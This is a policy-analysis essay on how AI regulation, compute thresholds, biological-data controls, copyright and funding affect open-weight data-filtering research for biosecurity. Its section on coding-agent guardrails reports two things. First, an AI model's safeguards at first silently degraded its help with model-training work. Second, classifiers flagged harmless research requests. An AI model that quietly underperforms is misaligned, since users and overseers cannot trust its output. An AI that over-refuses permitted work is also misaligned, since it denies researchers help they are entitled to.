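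In theory, officials could name a small model in the same way. Anthropic could comply because it ran the models on its own computers, but EleutherAI cannot control copies that people have already downloaded. American export rules also generally exclude published technology. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they act at the right points.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

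- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including biological risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

None of the four concerns whether a company may publish weights. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies already had several of the practices in place. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety.

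EleutherAI and Ai2 did not sign the accord, so they have no duties under it. A board committee and an outside auditor would be out of proportion to an experiment that costs $31,000 per model. The signatories said it might eventually make sense to make the measures law. Such a law would need to define "frontier" in a way that excludes small laboratories.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills introduced or drafted in 2026 would give the government stronger powers, and their effect on research would depend on which models they covered. A Senate draft is the most relevant to open releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care and the government to be able to block unsafe models. The government would have to block an open-weight model before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

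The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both exclude small developers by a very wide margin. If the draft overrode those two laws, whether small developers were covered would depend on the definition Congress adopted.

A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company can switch off a model it hosts, but not copies that others have downloaded, so a law requiring every developer to be able to switch off every copy would amount to a ban on open weights for the models it covered.

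California's legislature faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a broader predecessor of SB 53 that also required developers to be able to shut down their models. After open-source developers objected, the legislature limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but the governor still vetoed the bill.

Two other bills concern who oversees frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would place oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, told Fortune that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". According to Mills, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, would add mandatory requirements to the voluntary arrangements.

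Congress is also advancing a bill to promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). The bill would not harm Olmo or Pythia, and might help them.

### How regulators count compute

Deep Ignorance reports about a third more compute than the usual approximation gives because it counts repeated operations. The European Commission accepts either kind of estimate, so two acceptable figures for the same training run could differ by that much.

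This could matter only for a model just under a threshold. If repeated operations raise the total from 6PD to 8PD, the choice of method changes the result when

7.5 × 10²² < 6PD < 10²³.

A model with 7 billion parameters would be in this range if trained on about 1.8 to 2.4 trillion tokens. SB 53 refers only to the amount of computing power used in training, so it is unclear whether repeated operations count. But no research model discussed here is close enough to 10²⁶ operations for that to matter.

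It would make more difference if regulators added up all the models in an experiment. Deep Ignorance appears to have involved four pretraining runs and six annealing runs, which together took about

3.14 × 10²² × (4 × 500 + 6 × 50) ÷ 550 ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is over the EU's lower threshold. The 16 Pythia models together used about 8.9 × 10²² FLOP, just under it. But the EU guidelines and both state laws set their thresholds for a single model, and none of them combines the compute of separately trained models.

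The guidelines treat a provider's later work on a pretrained model as part of that model's life cycle, so two models annealed from the same pretraining run might count as one. For Deep Ignorance, a second annealing run would add only about 9% to the total.

Under the most natural reading of the state laws, a researcher doesn't become a frontier developer by downloading a very large open-weight model to try out an unlearning method, even if the model's original training exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The laws count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, but both define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. Here the original developer used it, not the researcher.

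Filtering experiments could also exceed the European threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Researchers who wanted a stronger baseline than Deep Ignorance's might keep the size at 7 billion parameters and train for longer, crossing the threshold at about 2.4 trillion tokens. At Olmo 3's reported training speed and $2 per chip-hour, each model would cost about $170,000, which a well-funded academic group could afford. Above the threshold, the researchers would need to rely on the research exemption or comply with the copyright and summary duties.

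### Who can move the thresholds?

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes so that "frontier model" still describes the most advanced models. It must consider the views of academics and the open-source community, among others. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

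The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have made changes easier by having a state agency update the definition of a covered model each year by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Under New York's amended law, the new state office can add reporting requirements for the developers it covers and recommend updates to the law, but it has no express power to change the 10²⁶ figure.

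Thresholds are easier to change in Europe. The Act lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold through secondary legislation. The 10²³ threshold exists only in guidelines, which the Commission can revise at any time. Orrick expects them to change as the technology does.

As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed any fixed compute threshold, which gives regulators a reason to raise it. A higher threshold could help keep small models exempt. But regulators will have a reason to lower it if small models become more dangerous, which could happen if better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute.

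### Rules that don't depend on compute

A rule could instead apply to models that do well on tests of dangerous abilities. Any sensible version would probably not restrict the Deep Ignorance models, because they are so weak. But a crude version might restrict the weights of any model that scored above 50% on WMDP-Bio. That would allow the filtered models, which score around 40%, to be released but block their unfiltered baseline, which scores 52.8%. Outsiders would then lose the comparison they need to check whether the filter worked.

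The same cutoff would cover OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so it would restrict much of the supply of small open models. Testing whether a model actually helps with laboratory work would be a better basis for a rule, but such a test would be harder to run and more expensive for a small developer.

Governor Gavin Newsom gave the main argument for looking beyond size when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The protein and DNA models are the obvious candidates. Fine-tuning the largest filtered protein model until it recovered viral knowledge cost less than $80, and no frontier threshold would apply to fine-tuning on that scale.

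A rule based on biological content would reach such models. If lawmakers kept the 2023 order's focus on biological sequences but dropped its compute threshold, the rule would cover every model in the protein study, even the smallest, with 8 million parameters. It would cover a text model like Deep Ignorance only if it extended to scientific papers. These made up only about 2% of all its training text, so the model would fall under a rule for models "trained on virology papers" but not one for models "trained primarily on biology."

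Other rules might depend on where a model comes from. In the summer of 2026, Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. Such a ban would not affect work on Olmo or Pythia, but it could stop American researchers from using models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on which Nutter and colleagues tested grafting. A Senate bill in January 2025 would have gone further by banning imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China, with no minimum model size. Weights on a public website are available in China, so a ban like that could affect even a very small model.

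### Two views of the risk to research

People who support frontier rules say that a high threshold spares small research by design. SB 53's findings mention the need to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes a light-touch approach to the largest developers. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend training compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, because developers can estimate it before they begin training and outsiders can check it more easily than they can check abilities.

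The laws now in force probably don't reach these research models. The compute threshold is 3,200 times what Deep Ignorance used, so even an unexpected reading of the law is unlikely to cover its models.

Open-model developers tend to worry about future laws, with some precedent. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that covered every foundation model, including open-source ones, with no compute threshold. Developers would have had to assess risks, document their data and register each model in a public database. Pythia, released only months earlier, would have counted as a foundation model.

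That July, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and others published a position paper in which they asked for proportionate requirements for foundation models, a workable research exemption, and an assurance that putting open-source components in a public repository would not by itself bring developers under the Act. The final law included much of what they asked for. Their worry was reasonable at the time, and the outcome shows that lawmakers will sometimes fix a broad definition if small developers notice it early enough.

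Some people want much lower thresholds. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Under that treaty, training Olmo 3 32B would be illegal, and inspectors would monitor the training of Pythia 12B, Deep Ignorance and Olmo 3 7B. No government has adopted anything like it. However, California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

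Sara Hooker raised a different objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold will soon pick out the wrong models. This is a fair criticism of compute as a measure of danger, but a rule that tested for danger directly could be worse for a small laboratory. The laboratory might have to run expensive evaluations to prove that the law doesn't apply, whereas it can estimate training compute in a minute by multiplying parameters by tokens.

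Companies made the largest public defence of open weights in 2026. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), they argued that America's leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem and not on any single frontier model. Tom's Hardware listed the model developers Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection among the signatories, and all five already publish weights. The letter emphasises competition, innovation and customers' control over their technology. Those are good reasons to keep open weights legal, but a law could satisfy the companies and still fail to protect research, for example by allowing open releases only from developers who can pay for an audit.

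Compliance costs are the most immediate of these concerns, since Olmo 3 already exceeds a European threshold. The remaining duties look manageable for Ai2, which spent $2.75 million on its 32-billion-parameter model. For a university group with one filtered model and one baseline, even a few weeks of legal work could take a large share of the budget. Much of that work would go into establishing whether the research exemption applies to weights on a public website. The Commission could settle this with a short addition to its guidelines, stating that matched models released for scientific comparison are research models even if anyone can download them.

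## What else could help or hinder this research?

A limit on large open-weight models could affect even a small filtering study, because researchers use large models as tools. These researchers also need text, labelled papers, chips and money, most of which other people supply.

### Helper models

O'Brien and colleagues trained the Deep Ignorance models from scratch, but they used several finished models to prepare the filter and the tests:

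| Model | What the team used it for | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Choosing blocklist terms, labelling about 75,000 web documents | Open weights |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles | Open weights |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Writing sample rewrites for Llama to imitate | Closed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Writing false biology and the open-book questions | Closed |
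| OpenAI o3 | Finding questions that don't work without answer choices | Closed |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, OLMo 2 32B | Finding questions that a model can guess | Open weights |

The filter depended most on Llama 3.3 70B. By the usual approximation, training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 200 times as much as for a Deep Ignorance model. No law in force sets a compute limit on open weights between those two levels, but such a limit would stop developers from publishing new models of Llama's size that researchers could use for filtering, without affecting the study's own models.

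A limit would probably do little immediate damage, because many people already have copies of Llama 3.3, and sorting documents by subject is cheap and doesn't take a frontier model. The labelling and rewriting took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 90 chip-hours at the speed the team's chips reached in training. Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text, but even at a tenth of that speed the work would cost under $2,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A limit would matter more to later researchers who want a helper model that can recognise practical laboratory advice or label text in many languages.

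One alternative is a fully open helper, such as Olmo 3 32B. Nobody seems to have tried it, but a trial would be quick because another team could score any replacement on the validation set that O'Brien and colleagues used to tune their instructions to Llama. That set included about 9,900 documents with labels from WMDP's makers. However, Olmo 3 32B took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a strict enough limit on training compute would cover it too.

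Closed models are another option for labelling, and Anthropic's filtering team used Claude for this in 2025. Newer Claude models may be less suitable. Anthropic warns that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 cover much dual-use biology, including virology, and doesn't recommend these models for professional biology research. It later retrained the classifier behind the safeguards to let more harmless questions through. But according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the new version still generally triggers on dual-use research content, which anyone using the model to label biothreat papers would have to give it.

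Anthropic's software can pass a flagged request to another model, so a single set of labels could come from two models of different ability. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a verification programme that gives life sciences organisations access to the company's most capable models for internal research. An AI laboratory that studies filters might not qualify.

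Some experiments needed no helper to identify the relevant data, because Roland and colleagues already knew which collection each virology paper came from, and the protein researchers could select sequences by the type of virus. Neither method would find a paragraph of virology within a web page.

### Controls on biological data

The main proposals to control biological data cover sequences and laboratory measurements, not the text that language models train on. They grew partly out of a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) recounts that more than 100 researchers then called for measures to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares such data controls to how people handle sensitive health records.

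The most detailed scheme comes from Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

| Level | Examples | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not named below, which is most biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed |
| BDL-2 | Measurements of which animals a virus can infect | For people with accredited identities |
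| BDL-3 | Measurements of how viruses spread between people, cause disease or evade immunity | With approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | The same for variants more dangerous than the natural virus | After screening in advance |

None of the examples is a scientific paper or a web page, so text would presumably count as BDL-0. But the definitions cover any data that could teach an AI system certain properties of viruses, so a paper that lists the mutations that help a virus spread might fit the wording of BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to replace the broad definitions with objective rules, and the board could decide how to classify such papers. They would apply the controls only to newly created data, so today's public text collections would not be affected.

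Filtering research on protein and DNA models could suffer more. A team needs viral sequences to train the unfiltered baseline but not the filtered model. Bloomfield and colleagues propose keeping BDL-3 and BDL-4 data in trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved researchers run their code on the data and take away only checked results. They would also ban exporting the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data. The team could then publish its filtered model but not its baseline, so outsiders couldn't compare the two.

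The same controls could make filtering more effective. An attacker would need relevant data to restore the missing knowledge, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling this data would reduce the worry about releasing models openly. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask for systematic tests of how including or excluding particular datasets changes a model's abilities. A filtering experiment with a matched baseline is one such test. So far they rely on a few cases, including ESM3, a protein model that did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left out viral proteins.

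Nobody has settled how far such controls should extend. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, favours tiered access but leaves open whether it should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range of data.

Congress has focused on making biological data easier to use. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up, describes two bills. The Web of Biological Data Act would streamline American researchers' access to the data (*Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource*, 2026). The second bill would have a federal agency set standards for making biological data ready for AI models (*AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*, 2026). NSCEB defines biological data as information measured, collected or aggregated from biological systems, and its *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* contrasts this with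 the internet text used to train chatbots.

A bill from September 2026 would direct the government's cybersecurity agency to strengthen protections for biotechnology and sensitive genomic data, according to *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber defenses for biotech* (Starks, 2026). That could make some genomic data harder to steal, but it wouldn't keep journal articles out of a language model's training data.

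### Copyright and the WMDP papers

Copyright claims could restrict access to open training data. O'Brien and colleagues say that companies keep their pretraining private partly because of the risk of copyright lawsuits. Publishing training data makes it easy for rights holders to search for infringing copies. In 2023, the website that hosted Books3, a collection of pirated books in Pythia's training data, took it down after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

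Filtering experiments become harder to repeat if some of the original training documents are no longer available. A team can still train a filtered model and an unfiltered baseline on the remaining documents. But it would have to pay for both training runs, because the old baseline would not be a fair comparison for the new filtered model.

Openly licensed text avoids most of this problem. In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on up to 2 trillion tokens of it, more than three times as many as a Deep Ignorance model was trained on. Researchers would still have to check that an unfiltered model trained on the Common Pile learns enough biology for filtering to have an effect.

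The TRAIN Act, a bill in Congress, would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out which of their works a developer had trained on. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as introduced. Owners can already search a public dataset without a subpoena, so the bill would mainly affect developers that keep their data secret. If it passed, secrecy would protect developers less from lawsuits, and openness would look a little less risky by comparison.

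Researchers must register before they can download the forget collection from the labelled papers that come with WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues used this collection to build the blocklist, train the classifier and attack the finished models. If its owners closed access, a new team would lose the best material for making and testing a filter.

The papers came from PubMed, so anyone building a replacement would mostly need the experts' selection. Li and colleagues have not published the keywords they used to keep sensitive topics out of the retain collection, or said which papers led to which questions. Another team could assemble a similar collection but couldn't reproduce this one exactly. Registration seems a reasonable compromise as long as the owners grant access promptly.

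### The documents that the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues released the unfiltered training data and the filtering code but, out of "an abundance of caution", did not release a separate collection of the documents that the filter removed. Their caution is understandable because such a collection would gather relevant text from hundreds of millions of documents, and someone could use it to fine-tune a model.

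The precaution probably achieves little for this experiment, because anyone can run a similar filter on the public data and get roughly the same documents. Most of these are harmless, and even the ones that the classifier rated most relevant worked less well as attack data than the WMDP papers, which researchers can access by registering.

The harm to replication is also modest. Repeating the team's complete filtering run would cost at most about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour, and the blocklist alone would cost much less. But a second team that rebuilt the filter might make slightly different choices and couldn't confirm that it had removed the same documents. That matters to someone investigating why the filtered model lost a particular piece of harmless biology knowledge.

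A more accurate filter would strengthen the case for withholding the documents it flags, because a perfect filter for real weapons knowledge would flag only dangerous documents. Publishing a list of document identifiers instead would be no safer if the original data were public, because anyone could look the documents up. The researchers who filtered training data for protein models withheld more, including the weights.

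Controlled access could solve part of the problem. Suppose that an outside reviewer, working in a trusted research environment, labels n randomly chosen documents and finds that a share p of them are relevant. The standard error of that share is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.11, the share that Llama 3.3 found among the flagged web documents, the standard error is about one percentage point. The reviewer could publish a precise estimate of how much harmless text the filter had removed without taking any documents out of the environment.

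Health researchers already work this way in systems such as England's OpenSAFELY. Training a language model inside such an environment would be much harder. Bloomfield and colleagues note that existing environments have not had to support large-scale AI training, and that doing so might require special clusters or a partnership with a big cloud company. If the rules also kept the baseline's weights inside, outsiders would have to trust its reported scores or apply for access.

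Delays in granting access could also hinder this research. Committees that control access to human genetic data for the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and researchers have few ways to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and a neutral body to hear appeals. Controlled access on those terms would be enough for checking a filter, but not for the open-ended testing that public weights allow.

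### Guardrails in coding agents

Researchers increasingly use coding agents to run their experiments, and the companies that make the agents can decide which experiments they help with. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included safeguards against work on developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes a passage of the system card that gives pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure (software that spreads one training run over many chips) as examples, and a filtering experiment needs both.

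At first, the safeguards made the model less effective without the user's knowledge. Goldman (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had reversed this policy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* says the company would instead openly switch such requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In an experiment, a researcher can work around a visible switch, but silently worse code could introduce a mistake into one of two training runs that are supposed to match.

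O'Brien wrote in 2026 that these guardrails had flagged ambitious attempts to make the infrastructure for his own pretraining research more efficient, especially the analysis of profiling traces, which record how long each operation takes on a chip. They did not interfere when Fable launched and monitored his training runs. He didn't yet know how much he lost by falling back to an Opus model, but thought this was the first time such guardrails might materially affect his research.

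This is one researcher's experience, and nobody else seems to have published a comparable account from work on data filtering. Other complaints were about the policy in general. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on Olmo, objected to a model becoming less intelligent without notice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the line between frontier development and other AI research, including safety research, is blurry, and that Anthropic's classifiers have often flagged harmless requests. This is good reason to expect false alarms, but it doesn't show how common they are.

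Losing an agent's help would probably add little to the cost of a study the size of *Deep Ignorance*. If the agent would have made training 10% faster, each model would take about 1,400 more chip-hours without it, or $2,800. Public training libraries such as GPT-NeoX and Olmo-core also already include much of the optimisation. The loss would be greater for a team trying a new architecture or training much larger models.

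Biothreat filtering is unusually likely to trigger the safeguards because it involves both model training and biology, which they cover. An agent might flag the training code or a list of virology terms. Researchers can switch to another company's agent or run an open-weight one themselves, so limits on open weights could also hinder this research. Anthropic could help by extending its verification scheme to researchers who pretrain models for safety work.

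### Money and machines

*Deep Ignorance* relied on donated chips, the $476,000 computing contract and the Isambard cluster, which the GW4 alliance of four British universities maintains with the Met Office. A Cambridge fellowship also partly supported O'Brien. A team without similar connections would need several sponsors or a single large one.

The experiment's figures give a rough price for a larger study. Let P be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. At $2 per chip-hour and the training speed that O'Brien and colleagues measured, one model costs

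$2 × (8.32 × P × D) ÷ (5.58 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600),

or about $1 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP. *Deep Ignorance* used about 80 tokens per parameter. If a team keeps that ratio, doubling the model's size also doubles the amount of text, so the cost goes up fourfold:

| Parameters | Training tokens | One filtered model and its baseline | Three of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 275 billion | $16,000 | $47,000 |
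| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | $63,000 | $188,000 |
| 13.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| 27.4 billion | 2.2 trillion | $1 million | $3 million |

Training three models of each kind at the three smaller sizes would cost just under $1 million. That would show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow, while partly accounting for chance differences between runs. Adding a single pair at the largest size would double the cost.

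These prices are optimistic. The same formula gives about $1.5 million for the main pretraining of Olmo 3 32B, which cost nearly $2 million by its developers' figures. The *Deep Ignorance* contract was also worth about 3.6 times the estimated cost of the models the team released. At the same ratio, the million-dollar study would need about $3.6 million for computing, before salaries. A team that reused published code and settings could probably spend less.

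Failed filters would add to the cost. Casper and colleagues point out that a team may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter doesn't work, and then have to start again. Trying several filters on small models first would reduce that risk, if those models know enough biology. A study in several languages would need labelled examples and a filter for each language, because the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist and pretraining text were in English.

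The US National Science Foundation contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the programme behind Ai2's new cluster. One per cent of that $152 million would cover the basic computing cost of nearly 50 models like those in *Deep Ignorance*. But the programme is meant to produce open models for science in general, so someone would have to propose a filtering study and win time on the cluster.

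Britain has a newer source of money that is closer to the subject. In October 2026, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab is meant to use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats. That work may or may not include pretraining experiments. The UK AI Security Institute would be a natural partner because it has already taken part in two filtering studies. A $3.6 million scaling study would take about 1% of the lab's maximum budget.

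### How official reports use the evidence

Governments and their advisers have a reason to fund repeat experiments, because official and expert reports already rely on the first results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering is 10 times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, and warns that filtering may affect useful abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar figure, more than tenfold. Both figures match the main result of *Deep Ignorance*, so the two reports are probably citing that result rather than confirming it independently.

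The tenfold figure also doesn't hold in every experiment. In Rathi and Radford's experiment with medical text, document filtering had a much smaller advantage over unlearning.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences and says it doesn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks. The claim about performance is a little too strong, because the tests in *Deep Ignorance* could easily have missed damage to fields such as immunology. The framework is more careful about the remaining risks. It recommends several layers of defence because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, and because researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities.

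Developers and regulators may soon use these documents to make release decisions. Repeating the central comparison with three filtered models and three baselines would cost about $188,000 in computing at the prices above, plus the cost of fixing any problems. That seems a low price for checking a figure that now appears in international guidance.
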